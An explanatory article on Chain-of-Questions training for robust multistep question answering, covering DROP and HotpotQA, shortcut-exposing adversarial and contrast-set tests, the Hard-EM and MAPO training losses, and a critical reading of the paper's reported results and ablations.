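# Chain-of-Questions Training for Robust Multistep Question Answering

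## Why do models that do well on multistep questions fail when the test is changed?

Multistep question answering is the part of machine reading concerned with questions that no single fact in a text will answer. The reader has to combine several facts, or find them and then count, compare or subtract. Take the question "How many years after Pegu fell did the king die?" The passage that goes with it dates the fall of Pegu, a Burmese city, to December 1599 and the king's death to 3 March 1606. The question breaks down into three sub-questions, shown here with their sub-answers:

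1. Return the year that Pegu fell. (1599)
2. Return the year that the king died. (1606)
3. Return the difference of #2 and #1. (7)

The "#1" and "#2" in the last line stand for the results of the earlier steps. (The true interval is a little over six years; the decomposition simply subtracts calendar years.)

Chain-of-Questions trains a small language model to produce such a list itself, one sub-question and sub-answer at a time, and to give the last sub-answer as its answer to the whole question. Zhu, Thomason and Jia (2023), all at the University of Southern California, introduced the method at the EMNLP conference in *Chain-of-Questions Training with Latent Answers for Robust Multistep Question Answering* (unrelated papers have nearly the same name). They wanted a model that stays accurate when someone alters the test.

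The three acknowledge a research grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose focus areas include risks from advanced AI. According to its records, the foundation recommended giving the university $320,000, spread over three years, for Jia's early-career research on robustness "as a means to improve AI safety".

### Two benchmarks and how researchers score them

Researchers in this field mostly score answers by F1, which measures the word overlap between the predicted answer and the correct one. Suppose the correct answer is "World's Best Goalkeeper" and a model answers "IFFHS World's Best Defender" (the IFFHS is a federation of football statisticians). Two of the model's four words are right, so its precision P is 2/4. Those two words cover two of the three words in the correct answer, so its recall R is 2/3. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), which is 0.57 here, or 57 on the usual scale from 0 to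 100. Because a plainly wrong answer can score this high, researchers often also report exact match, the share of answers that match the correct one word for word.

The Pegu question comes from *DROP*, a benchmark that Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) built to force models to do more than find a matching phrase. They paid crowd workers to write 96,567 questions about Wikipedia passages rich in numbers, mostly American football reports and history articles. Workers could submit only questions that an existing reading model got wrong as they wrote. To say which kicker kicked the most field goals in a game, for instance, a reader must find every field goal, sort them by kicker and count. The best existing system scored 32.7 F1, while human experts scored 96.4. Dua and colleagues also made the scoring stricter for numbers, giving an answer zero F1 if its numbers differ from those in the correct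 answer, even if other words match.

HotpotQA tests whether a model can combine facts from different places. To build it, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) usually showed crowd workers two Wikipedia paragraphs connected by a hyperlink and asked for a question that needs both. One worker asked which team the most valuable player of a 2015 college basketball tournament plays for. The first paragraph names the player, Buddy Hield, and the second gives his team, the Sacramento Kings. Hield is the "bridge" between them. Other questions compare two things, such as the number of members in two rock bands. In the standard version of the test, the model receives the two useful paragraphs shuffled among eight distractors, which a search program picked from Wikipedia because their wording resembles the question.

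### The shortcut and the planted paragraph

Some questions written to require two steps can be answered in one. *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (Jiang and Bansal, 2019) discusses a HotpotQA question that asks what the IFFHS voted the father of Kasper Schmeichel to be in 1992. The model is meant to identify Kasper's father, Peter, and then find that he was voted "World's Best Goalkeeper". But none of the distractors mentions anyone else who won an IFFHS vote that year, so a model can find the answer by looking for "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992", without working out who the father is. Surface cues that give the right answer without the intended reasoning are called shortcuts.

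Jiang and Bansal found a shortcut of this kind in 26 of 50 randomly chosen bridge questions. Yang and colleagues had estimated that only about 6% of their questions could be answered from one of the two paragraphs. Both findings can be true, because a keyword match can lead a model to the answer without justifying it, as long as nothing else in the supplied paragraphs matches.

In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) trained a model that reasons in a single step. It reached 67 F1 on HotpotQA, about level with the best models designed for several steps. They also withheld some of the necessary paragraphs from human readers, who still answered over 80% of the questions. Some questions asked for such a specific type of thing that the paragraphs shown contained only one candidate. If people can do this too, much of the fault lies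 with the questions, and a high score on them is weak evidence that a model reasons in several steps.

Jiang and Bansal therefore added paragraphs in which the same shortcut leads to a wrong answer. For example, one question asks for the headquarters of the company where the singer Sachin Warrier once worked as a software engineer. The company is Tata Consultancy Services, and the answer is Mumbai. A program copies the paragraph about the company and replaces "Mumbai" with "Delhi", one of the ten nearest neighbours of "Mumbai" in a table of word vectors. It also replaces the company's name with the title of an unrelated article, because otherwise the company would have headquarters in two cities and the question would be ambiguous. The new paragraph describes "Valencia Street Circuit Limited", an Indian technology company with its headquarters in Delhi. Warrier never worked there, so the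 correct answer is still Mumbai. With this paragraph added, the model that had answered "Mumbai" answered "Delhi".

Two precautions make the test fairer. A model might learn to ignore any paragraph whose title appears nowhere else, so the program adds a genuine paragraph with the same title as each fake. Each new paragraph also replaces an old distractor, so the number of paragraphs stays the same. When Jiang and Bansal checked 50 altered questions by hand, they found no fake that contradicted the correct answer.

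Jiang and Bansal reported exact match because a fake answer often shares words with the true one and would earn partial credit, as "World's Best Defender" did above. When they planted four fakes for each paragraph containing the answer, a strong single-step model of the time fell from 42.32 to 26.67. Even a model with a component for directing two successive steps of reasoning fell from 47.68 to 34.71. Extra look-alike paragraphs may make any reading task harder, but the single-step model was also following keywords into the fakes. In 96.3% of the cases where the fakes turned its right answer into a wrong one, the new answer included text from a fake paragraph. The averages probably understate the effect on bridge questions, because they include comparison questions, about a fifth of the total, which Jiang and Bansal left unchanged.

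Training the single-step model on planted paragraphs brought its score back up to 37.65. But planting paragraphs cannot make some questions require two steps. For example, one question asks who produced Jennifer Kent's directorial debut, and a single sentence names the film, its director and its producers.

### Editing the question itself

DROP has its own regularities. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, point out that "2" is the most frequent answer to its "How many" questions, that questions about the order of events usually follow the order of the passage, and that a large fraction of questions don't require combining steps. New questions from the same kind of crowd worker would have the same regularities, so experts instead slightly edited existing test items, usually in ways that change the correct answer. They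 call each group of edited items a contrast set.

For DROP, they made three kinds of edits. They added reasoning steps, particularly to questions about history and census passages, which had fewer steps than the football questions. They reversed meanings, turning "shortest" into "longest" or "How many countries" into "Which countries". They also changed the order of events in the question, the passage or the dates.

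A question from the original DROP shows why the last kind of edit is so revealing. The passage says that King Charles sailed to Castile in 1517 and travelled to Barcelona in May 1518, and the question asks which he visited first. The answer is Castile, and a model can get it by picking whichever place the passage mentions first. Now suppose an editor moves the Barcelona journey to 1516 and leaves every other word alone. The answer becomes Barcelona, and the model that went by position still answers Castile. (Had the editor only swapped the two names in the question, the answer would have stayed the same, so not every edit of this type changes it.)

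Three annotators took about 16 hours to produce 947 edited items in 623 contrast sets. MTMSN, a leading DROP model of the period, scored 79.9 F1 on the original test but 54.2 on the edited items. It answered every item correctly, including the original, in only 39% of the sets.

That drop could come from both broken shortcuts and harder questions. Gardner and colleagues tested people on four of their ten contrast sets and found them nearly as good on the edited items as on the originals, but DROP was not among the four. Adding a reasoning step surely makes a question harder. Yet in a breakdown of 100 edited items, MTMSN scored 67.5 F1 where the annotators had added steps, 53.2 where they had reversed a meaning and 47.3 where they had reordered events. It did best on the edits that lengthen the reasoning and worst on those that mostly rearrange it. The groups are small, and the last has only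 25 items, but the pattern is what one would expect of a model that relied on word order.

The planted paragraphs and the edited questions thus catch different failures. Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets. An adversarial example keeps the correct answer the same and is designed to make the model give a different one, while a contrast set usually changes the correct answer to test whether the model's answer changes too. A model can pass one test and fail the other. If "Mumbai" is changed to "Pune" in the real paragraph about Tata, a model that matches keywords will correctly answer "Pune". It goes wrong only when a second paragraph contains the same keywords. A paragraph about another king may not mislead a model that ignores dates, but the model fails when the dates are swapped.

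Neither test can prove that a model has learned the task. Gardner and colleagues say that their own sets can reveal when a model has not learned it, through a low score, but that a high score means only that the model handled the particular changes someone thought of.

### Sub-questions without sub-answers

One remedy for models that skip steps is to make them take the steps one by one. The earlier systems DecompRC, ONUS and RERC tried this for questions like those in HotpotQA, each using one model to split the question and another to answer the parts. Zhu and colleagues object that training the answering model requires other question-answering data, and that these systems split questions by matching the names of people, places and things. Such matching suits the Schmeichel question but does not carry over naturally to subtraction or counting.

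BERT-Calculator and NeRd, two systems built for DROP, instead read the passage and write a short program, such as a subtraction of two numbers, for a computer to run. The arithmetic is reliable, but the model must write the whole program before seeing the result of any part. Zhu and colleagues argue that this leaves more room for simple shortcuts than answering in steps that can each build on the last answer. Their argument is plausible, but they designed a rival method, and test scores are needed to support the claim.

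To train a model to take steps, one needs examples of steps. Wolfson, Geva and colleagues (2020), in *BREAK It Down*, supplied them in a format called question decomposition meaning representation, or QDMR. A QDMR is an ordered list of short instructions in plain English, like the three lines about Pegu. Each instruction performs one of 13 kinds of operation, such as selecting things, filtering them, counting them or comparing two results, and it can refer back to an earlier result by number. For reading benchmarks there is also a coarser version that merges some operations. One question asks when a certain animated character first appeared, and identifies the character only by the actress who voices it and the actress only by her part in a television sitcom. Its coarse decomposition, in paraphrase, has three steps:

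1. Return the actress who had the part of Pearl Gallagher.
2. Return the cartoon character that #1 voices.
3. Return the year of #2's first appearance.

Wolfson and colleagues collected decompositions for 83,978 questions from ten datasets, including DROP and HotpotQA. Annotators could use only words from the question, a list of 66 function words and the numbered references, which kept the wording consistent. Experts reviewed a sample of 500 decompositions and judged 97.4% correct. In a version of HotpotQA where the system must find its own paragraphs in Wikipedia, searching step by step with the human decompositions raised a standard model's F1 from 43.3 to 52.4.

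But the annotators saw only the questions, not the passages, because Wolfson and colleagues wanted a description of the question alone that would work equally well for a text, a database or a picture. The annotators could tell that the year of Pegu's fall was needed, but not what year it was. *When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?* (2022) confirms that the data gives the correct answer only to the main question. For the Pegu example, the training data therefore includes the three sub-questions and the final answer, 7, but not the intermediate answers, 1599 and 1606.

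## How can a model learn to answer sub-questions when no answers to them are given?

A trained Chain-of-Questions model reads the question and the passage, then writes a sub-question and its sub-answer. The model runs again with both added to the end of its input, producing the next pair. When it attaches an end tag to a sub-question, it stops after answering it and uses that sub-answer as the final answer.

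On the Pegu question, the loop ran three times and gave 1599, 1606 and 7. In the output that Zhu and colleagues print, the third sub-question is "return difference of 1606 and 1599", where the human decomposition had "#2 and #1". The model writes its earlier answers into the later sub-question, so if it had dated the fall of Pegu to 1600, it would have written a different subtraction.

The training loop differs from the test-time loop only in where the earlier sub-questions come from. During training, they come from the annotated decomposition (a QDMR) or from a parser trained to imitate the annotators. At test time, the model writes them itself. The earlier sub-answers are the model's own guesses in both cases, so training gives it practice in coping with bad sub-answers but not with badly worded sub-questions, which stay in the input and can mislead every later step.

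Writing sub-questions is the easier half of the task, because the training data contain the wording to aim for. Training adjusts a model so as to reduce a number called the loss. When the right text is known, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that text: 0.11 if the probability is 0.9, and 2.30 if it is 0.1. Zhu and colleagues add this up over the n sub-questions:

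$$L_{sub} = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p(q_j \mid q, c, q_{1:j-1}, \hat{a}_{1:j-1})$$

q is the question, c the passage, q_j the sub-question at step j, and â the sub-answers the model has predicted so far. The bar means "given". The target stays the same whether or not the earlier sub-answers are right. If the model's first guess is 1588, it still learns to ask next for the year the king died.

### Committing to one set of answers

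The sub-answers have no such target, except the last one, 7. The years 1599 and 1606 are latent variables, which the model needs but the training data do not contain. Trying every pair of sub-answers to see which lead to 7 would mean checking about 404 million pairs, even if the model could only copy phrases from a 200-word passage, which contains 20,100 of them.

Zhu and colleagues therefore use beam search, which extends only the most probable partial sequences. They keep five sub-answers to the first sub-question and extend each with five sub-answers to the second, which makes 25 sequences. At each later step, they extend the 25 sequences to 125 and keep the 25 with the highest scores. A sequence's score is the product of the probabilities of all its sub-questions and sub-answers. A complete sequence of sub-answers, such as 1599, 1606, 7, is called a trajectory.

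The right trajectory may not be among the 25. Zhu and colleagues are optimistic because about 10% of the annotated decompositions for DROP and HotpotQA have only one step, and in those the sub-answer is the final answer, which the data contain. They hypothesize that a model that learns to answer these questions may apply that skill to single steps of longer ones, but they report no test of this.

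The next job is to pick a trajectory to learn from. Expectation-maximization, or EM, is an old method for learning from incomplete data, which alternates between estimating the missing values with the current model and retraining the model on the estimates. Ordinary EM weighs all possible values by their probability. Hard-EM commits to one. Zhu and colleagues set the last sub-answer to the known answer, 7, and fill in the others with the pair from the beam that gives 7 the highest probability. They then treat the whole sequence, written ã, as if it were correct:

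$$L_{HardEM} = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p(\tilde{a}_j \mid q, c, q_{1:j}, \tilde{a}_{1:j-1}) + L_{sub}$$

For the Pegu question, this makes six terms, three for the sub-answers and three for the sub-questions. The update makes the chosen pair more probable, and the next search uses the updated model.

*A Discrete Hard EM Approach for Weakly Supervised Question Answering* (2019) had already applied Hard-EM to question answering and improved on earlier methods by 2 to 10 percentage points across six tasks. In that work, however, the candidate solutions could be listed in advance and included the correct one, whereas a beam may not include it.

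A wrong pair can also lead to the right answer. Suppose the beam also contains 1600 and 1607 (an invented example). Both years are wrong, but their difference is 7. Zhu and colleagues write that Hard-EM helps to filter out such spurious trajectories, and it does discard all trajectories but one. But their formula, as printed, compares only how probable 7 is given each pair, and ignores how probable the pairs themselves are once they are in the beam. Say the model gives the correct pair a probability of 0.30 and then gives 7 a probability of 0.90, while for the wrong pair these probabilities are 0.02 and 0.92. The printed rule selects the wrong pair because 0.92 is more than 0.90. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the probability of the whole trajectory, which would favour the correct pair by 0.27 to about 0.018.

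The passage limits such coincidences somewhat. The quoted part mentions 1599 and 1606 but neither 1600 nor 1607, and a reading model mostly copies what is there. Coincidences are more likely in a football report full of yardages. *From Language to Programs* (Guu, Pasupat and colleagues, 2017), which is about turning English instructions into short programs, shows how common they can be. One instruction moves "the man in the yellow hat" to the left of a woman in blue, but a program that moves whoever has a red shirt to position 1 happens to produce the same scene. On average, at least 1,600 programs per training example gave the correct result, and almost all of them misrepresented the instructions. The programming language has many ways to refer to the same person, so this figure doesn't indicate how often two dates in a history article mislead, but it shows that a correct result can be very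 weak evidence that the steps leading to it were right.

### Learning from the final score

Zhu and colleagues combine Hard-EM with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to a high reward. Here, each sub-answer is an action, and the reward for a sequence of sub-answers is the F1 score of the last one, from 0 to 1.

Zhu and colleagues adapt MAPO, an algorithm that Liang, Norouzi and colleagues (2018) developed in *Memory Augmented Policy Optimization for Program Synthesis and Semantic Parsing* for turning questions about tables into programs. MAPO keeps successful trajectories in memory, so a rare success is not lost if the model fails to find it again. The original version stores any trajectory with a reward above zero. That would be too lenient when the reward is F1, so Zhu and colleagues store only trajectories that score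 above 0.8. This threshold would exclude "World's Best Defender", the wrong answer that scored 0.57 in the earlier example.

Each update on a question uses the five best trajectories in the beam that are not yet in memory, plus up to five from memory. Suppose there are three stored trajectories. That makes eight in all, and the stored share is 3/8. The printed formula then gives these weights:

- each stored trajectory: (3/8) / 8 = 0.047, times its reward
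- each new trajectory: (5/8) / 8 = 0.078, times its reward

Each result is multiplied by the negative log-probability of that trajectory's sub-answers, and the products are summed. A new trajectory that ends in 7 has a reward of 1, so it keeps its full weight of 0.078. If it ends in 6, the reward is 0 and its sub-answers drop out of the sum. A stored success never counts for more than a new one, because there are five new trajectories and at most five stored ones. Adding the average of L_sub over the eight trajectories completes the MAPO loss.

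Liang and colleagues instead weight the memory by the total probability that the current model assigns to the trajectories in it. They split the expected reward, which is the sum over all possible trajectories of probability times reward, into a part for the stored trajectories and a part for the rest. If the three stored trajectories had probabilities of 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, the stored part would have a weight of 0.20 and the rest 0.80. Liang and colleagues do not use the ratio of counts, 3/8 here, although Zhu and colleagues' appendix presents it as part of the original method.

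The other change is where the new trajectories come from. Liang and colleagues draw them at random from the model and reject any already in memory. Zhu and colleagues take them from the beam, because sampling from a large model is slow and the beam yields better candidates. They still call the result an "unbiased stratified sampling estimator", but it is no longer unbiased, because its average over many repetitions need not equal the true value. For example, suppose a model has just three possible trajectories, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the last earns a reward of 1. The expected reward is 0.2. A single random draw returns the rewarded trajectory a fifth of the time, so the estimates average 0.2. A beam of two always returns the first two trajectories, so the estimate is always 0.

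Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019) point out in *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* that ordinary beam search "cannot be used to construct statistical estimators" because it is deterministic. They show that adding the right kind of random noise to the log-probabilities turns the beam into a random sample without duplicates. Kool and colleagues (2020) derive an unbiased estimator from such samples in *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement*. Chain-of-Questions uses neither the noisy beam search nor the estimator.

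Bias of this sort need not do much harm. Liang and colleagues introduced some on purpose by setting a minimum weight for the memory of stored successes. A poor model gives those successes almost no probability, so without the minimum they would barely affect training. Removing it cut accuracy on WikiTableQuestions, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia tables, from 42.3% to below 10%. Guu and colleagues point out that beams also have an advantage over random sampling. When one program has nearly all the probability, random draws return it repeatedly, while a beam must also include other programs. Zhu and colleagues lose a theoretical guarantee, and the case for their version has to rest on test scores.

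Lucky trajectories are the bigger worry. The pair 1600 and 1607 earns a full reward, enters the memory and is reused in later updates. Agarwal, Liang and colleagues (2019) measured how much such trajectories can hurt generalization in *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards*. They used MAPO to train an agent to follow written directions through small mazes with deadly traps. In one condition, the memory held only routes that followed the directions. In the other, it also held routes that reached the goal while ignoring them. Success on the training mazes was about 100% in both conditions, but success on new mazes was 92.6% in the first and 69.8% in the second. These are toy mazes, and the experimenters planted the bad routes. However, the difference was not visible in the training scores, and a reading model trained on final answers would be open to the same problem.

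Researchers disagree about how to weight several successful trajectories for one question. Liang and colleagues argue that training equally on all trajectories with the same reward encourages spurious ones, so they weight trajectories by the model's own probabilities. Guu and colleagues favour more equal weights because, if a spurious program is already 100 times as probable as the correct one, weighting by probability gives the spurious program about 99% of the update. In the example with three stored trajectories, the formula in Chain-of-Questions gives equal weight to those with equal reward. This helps if the model currently prefers 1600 and 1607, but hurts if it already prefers the true years.

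### Why training starts with Hard-EM

MAPO on its own learns poorly at first because it multiplies every sub-answer term by a reward. An untrained model rarely reaches the right answer, so most terms are zero or close to it and there is little to learn from. A numeric answer that is close but wrong gets no reward. If the model correctly finds the years 1599 and 1606 but then answers 6, the reward is zero even though both years are right.

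*$S^3$-R1* (2026) describes the same problem in models that search for documents, where a model that makes three perfect searches but fails the last step gets no reward. It instead averages the score for the final answer with the share of the necessary documents that the model found. *GlobalRAG* (2025) rewards each sub-answer for its similarity to a known correct one, so its sub-answers are not latent.

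Liang and colleagues avoided the slow start by filling the memory in advance, searching through 50,000 programs for each question in WikiTableQuestions. A search on that scale would take a lot of computation when each candidate requires several runs of a language model. Hard-EM can train even when no candidate produces the right answer, because it uses whichever candidate gives 7 the highest probability. But early choices may be poor, and the model learns from them as though they were correct.

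Zhu and colleagues therefore shift from one loss to the other as training goes on:

$$L = \lambda L_{MAPO} + (1 - \lambda) L_{HardEM}$$

The weight λ is the share of training examples with at least one trajectory in memory. It starts at 0, so the model trains only on the Hard-EM loss at first. When 40% of the examples have a stored trajectory, the loss is 0.4 times the MAPO loss plus 0.6 times the Hard-EM loss. Both losses include L_sub, which trains the model to write sub-questions, so that term keeps its full weight throughout training.

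The whole training set shares one λ, so a question with nothing in memory also moves towards MAPO as the model succeeds on others. Any trajectory that scores above 0.8 counts towards λ, so a stored trajectory with the wrong years 1600 and 1607 raises it as much as one with the correct years.

### A calculator and two extra tasks

The method so far is the same for both benchmarks, but Zhu and colleagues made an addition for each, and the scores depend heavily on those additions. For DROP, they added a calculator, because language models as small as theirs are bad at arithmetic. The models are versions of T5, a family of text-generating models, and the larger of the two sizes has 770 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

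The calculator works only on the last sub-question, the only place where Zhu and colleagues expect a DROP decomposition to need arithmetic. It matches keywords in that sub-question to one of seven operations: maximum, minimum, sum, difference, multiplication, division and a choice between alternatives ("or"). "Higher" indicates the maximum, for example, and "less" the minimum. Given "return difference of 1606 and 1599", the calculator subtracts and gets 7. It adds the result to the model's input after a marker, and the model then writes its answer. If the calculator cannot interpret the sub-question, the model answers without it. The seven operations do not include counting, although DROP has many "How many" questions.

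A calculator removes arithmetic errors, so the correct years now reliably give 7. But wrong years that are seven apart, such as 1600 and 1607, also give 7. The final answer is therefore better evidence that the two years are seven apart, but no better evidence that they are the right years.

HotpotQA seldom needs arithmetic, and the additions for this dataset train the model to find the relevant text. For each question, the dataset marks the sentences a reader needs, called supporting facts. At every pass through the loop, the model also has to predict these sentences and the position of the answer in the text, and Zhu and colleagues add the errors on both tasks to the loss. The sub-answers remain latent, but less completely than in DROP, because identifying the two sentences that matter leaves far fewer places where the intermediate answer could be.

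### Other methods that leave the reasoning latent

Chain-of-Questions leaves only the sub-answers for the model to discover. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) treats the whole rationale, all the text a model writes between the question and its answer, as latent. Its method, TRICE, also keeps a memory of one rationale per question. At each step the model samples a new rationale, which replaces the stored one if it leads to the correct answer. TRICE aims to raise the probability of the correct answer averaged over all possible rationales, whereas Hard-EM relies on a single one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, TRICE reached 74.7% without human-written rationales, against 58.6% for training on human-written ones. Phan and colleagues did not formally evaluate the reasoning in the rationales.

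*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) goes further by leaving the reasoning unconstrained. Its first model, R1-Zero, made 16 attempts at each question and earned rewards for a correct final answer and for keeping to a set format. (The better-known R1 also trained on worked examples.) Each attempt is scored against the average of its group, so the model learns nothing when all 16 fail equally, much as in MAPO's slow start. R1-Zero did not use Hard-EM, but it began from a far larger model. The supplement to the journal version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, credits earlier training on large amounts of mathematics and code with enabling that model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats reasoning traces as latent variables and shows that reinforcement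 learning with right-or-wrong rewards, including the algorithm behind R1-Zero, fits the same mathematical framework. These methods resemble Chain-of-Questions because they address the same problem, a known answer with unknown steps before it, but the resemblance does not imply that they grew out of Chain-of-Questions.

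## How much robustness does the method add, and which parts add it?

Zhu and colleagues trained T5-Base and the larger T5-Large on DROP. For HotpotQA they used LongT5-Base, a variant of T5 that accepts longer inputs, because four Wikipedia paragraphs exceed T5's limit of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). They tested each model on the benchmark's ordinary validation questions and on an altered set. The altered sets were DROP-CS, the 947 DROP items edited by experts, and HotpotQA-ADV, which here has 3,627 HotpotQA questions with planted paragraphs. All scores are F1 and date from 2023.

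| Benchmark | Model | Original | Altered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Chain-of-Questions (T5-Large) | 84.4 | 67.9 | 16.5 |
| DROP | NeRd | 81.8 | 59.5 | 22.3 |
| DROP | Single-step baseline, given the sub-questions | 75.2 | 55.3 | 19.9 |
| DROP | GPT-3.5 with worked examples | 59.7 | 51.7 | 8.0 |
| HotpotQA | Chain-of-Questions (LongT5-Base) | 85.1 | 83.2 | 1.9 |
| HotpotQA | Single-step baseline (LongT5-Base) | 85.4 | 77.5 | 7.9 |
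| HotpotQA | Longformer | 85.6 | 77.7 | 7.9 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-3.5 with worked examples | 66.8 | 58.9 | 7.9 |

NeRd writes a short program for a computer to run. Longformer is a reading model designed for long texts. GPT-3.5, a much larger model from OpenAI, was not trained on either benchmark. It was given only a few examples with the steps written out, a technique called Chain-of-Thought prompting.

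Robustness can mean scoring high on the altered test or losing little compared with the original. Chain-of-Questions does both on HotpotQA, where it matches the other trained models on the original questions and beats them by more than five points on the altered ones. On DROP, it has the highest altered score in the table, but that score is still 16.5 points below its original one, a drop about twice as large as GPT-3.5's.

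A small drop means little if the model scored poorly to begin with. The smallest drop in the DROP experiments, 2.3 points, came from a T5-Base model that scored only 46.6 on the original questions. GPT-3.5 also had little chance to learn DROP's regularities from a handful of examples, while the trained models had up to 77,400 questions to learn them from. The score on the altered questions is a better guide for choosing between models. The drop is more useful as a warning against relying on the original score, and that warning still applies to Chain-of-Questions on DROP.

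The drops are also approximate, because the two tests contain different questions. The original DROP score covers 9,536 questions, while the edited questions are based on only 623 of them. Zhu and colleagues used the validation score to decide when to stop training, which may have slightly inflated the original scores.

### The numbers in the abstract

According to Zhu and colleagues' abstract, the method beats "strong neuro-symbolic methods" (neural networks that write programs, such as NeRd) by 9.0 F1 on DROP-CS. NeRd scored 59.5, so a lead of 9.0 would require a score of 68.5, which does not appear in the results. The method scored 67.9 with T5-Large, a lead of 8.4. It scored 68.2, a lead of 8.7, when the model started from TeaBReaC, which is extra pretraining on synthetic multistep questions.

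The introduction reports a lead of 16.8 points over GPT-3.5 on the same test. Adding that to GPT-3.5's score of 51.7 again gives 68.5, so the abstract and the introduction seem to share a score that is missing from the table. It could be left over from an earlier draft or come from one good run, but the published paper doesn't explain it. The 0.6-point difference is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.8 for the version with extra pretraining over three runs on DROP-CS, but 8.4 is the figure the table supports. The results section also gives a lead of 7.8 over all baselines, so the strongest one must have scored about 60.1, slightly above NeRd.

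The abstract's other number, a 24.3-point lead over GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA-ADV, does match the table, but GPT-3.5 was a weak baseline. The method leads Longformer by 5.5 points and a single-step LongT5 that also had the decompositions by 5.0. That LongT5 scored 85.2 on the original test and 78.2 on the altered one.

Part of the gap to GPT-3.5 probably comes from how GPT-3.5 worded its answers. If the correct answer is "Mumbai" and a model replies "Mumbai, Maharashtra, India", its precision is 1/3 and its recall is 1, so it gets 50 F1 for a correct answer. Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for short answers. When they left that request out, its F1 without worked examples fell by more than 10 points on both benchmarks. Even with the request, they had trouble getting clean answers. A model trained on thousands of HotpotQA answers learns how long its answers should be.

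GPT-3.5 scored higher on HotpotQA without worked examples (69.7) than with them (66.8), but lower on HotpotQA-ADV (57.1 without, 58.9 with). Zhu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 may be taking shortcuts when it is given no examples. The prompt without examples also included an instruction to think step by step, so the comparison is not quite between reasoning in steps and answering directly.

T5-Large also scored 3.5 points higher on the original DROP than GPT-4, which OpenAI had recently released. This was a striking result in 2023 for such a small model, although T5-Large had trained on questions from DROP. The comparison covers only the original test, where models can still use shortcuts to answer correctly.

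### What the calculator and the sub-answers add on DROP

Zhu and colleagues removed parts one at a time (ablation) to see what each contributes. Without the calculator, T5-Large fell from 84.4 to 78.1 on the original DROP questions and from 67.9 to 64.4 on the edited ones in DROP-CS. This version trails NeRd, which always has a computer to do its arithmetic, by 3.7 points on DROP but leads it by 4.9 on DROP-CS. The method therefore needs the calculator to beat NeRd on DROP, but it keeps more than half of its lead on DROP-CS without the calculator.

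The single-step baseline helps to show where that remaining lead comes from. It has the sub-questions in its input along with the passage, but it goes straight to the final answer. The calculator would be no use to it, since it produces no sub-answers to add or subtract, so the fair comparison is with Chain-of-Questions without the calculator:

- on DROP, 78.1 against 75.2, a lead of 2.9 points
- on DROP-CS, 64.4 against 55.3, a lead of 9.1 points

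Both models had decompositions, so answering the parts can account for the difference, but knowing how to split the question cannot. Answering in steps also helps three times as much on the edited test as on the other, whereas a general improvement in reading would be expected to help about equally on both. This is the paper's best evidence that sub-answers make a model more robust.

The gain on DROP-CS may not come entirely from greater robustness. Chain-of-Questions runs the model once per step, so it uses more computation on each question than the baseline. The experts who built DROP-CS also lengthened the reasoning in some questions, and a model that works in steps might do better on those without being any less prone to shortcuts. A breakdown by type of edit, like the one Gardner and colleagues made for MTMSN, could show whether the gain comes from handling longer reasoning or from relying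 less on shortcuts, but Zhu and colleagues do not give one.

### A milder HotpotQA-ADV

Jiang and Bansal's altered HotpotQA test had ten paragraphs per question and four or eight fakes for each paragraph containing the answer. Zhu and colleagues built a shorter test because they had trained their models on only the two useful paragraphs for each question, and ten paragraphs would have tested how well the models handle long inputs as much as anything else. They took questions with at least two misleading paragraphs available, out of a possible eight, picked two at random and shuffled them with the two useful ones.

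Two fake paragraphs are less likely to mislead a model than four or eight, but these models were trained without any irrelevant paragraphs. Every training paragraph was about the right people and places, so nothing in training rewarded checking for this. The single-step baseline's fall from 85.4 to 77.5 therefore combines the effect of misleading text with the effect of any extra text. Adding two ordinary distractors instead of two fakes would show how much each contributes, but the paper doesn't include this test. Training with ordinary distractors probably wouldn't have solved the problem, since the single-step model in Jiang and Bansal's experiments was trained with them and still lost over 15 points of exact match when tested on fakes.

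The altered test also has a different mix of questions. Comparison questions have no fakes, so requiring two fakes per question should remove nearly all of them, and only 3,627 of the 5,901 questions remain. Two models with the same average on the full set may score differently on this subset. Suppose that, without the fakes, Chain-of-Questions was already 3 points better than the baseline on those 3,627 questions and about 5 points worse on the rest. Their averages on the full set would still be nearly equal, but 3 points of its advantage on the altered test would not come from handling fakes better. There is no sign that this happened, but scores on the same 3,627 questions without the fakes are needed to rule it out.

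### The auxiliary tasks on HotpotQA

Without the two extra tasks of predicting the supporting facts and the answer's position, Chain-of-Questions fell to 78.1 on the original HotpotQA test and 76.5 on the altered one, below the plain single-step LongT5's 85.4 and 77.5. On their own, splitting the question and predicting the sub-answers therefore made the model worse on both tests.

Zhu and colleagues do not say whether the single-step baseline was also trained on the two tasks. If it was, the method's lead of about five points on HotpotQA-ADV comes from working in steps. Otherwise, some of the lead may come from the extra training signal, which could also be used to train a single-step model.

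Jiang and Bansal had already found that this signal can make a model much more robust, though not in every case. When they trained their single-step model to predict supporting facts as well, its exact match on the altered test rose from 26.67 to 34.00, while its score on the ordinary test hardly changed (42.32 to 43.12). They reasoned that a model that has to point to the evidence must also find the first step. But in their two-step model, the same training lowered the altered score from 34.71 to 32.30.

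Longformer, however, scored 77.7 on HotpotQA-ADV, almost the same as the single-step LongT5. Zhu and colleagues mention it as one of the models usually trained on supporting facts. If they trained it that way, the score suggests that predicting supporting facts was not enough to make a single-step model robust to these fakes.

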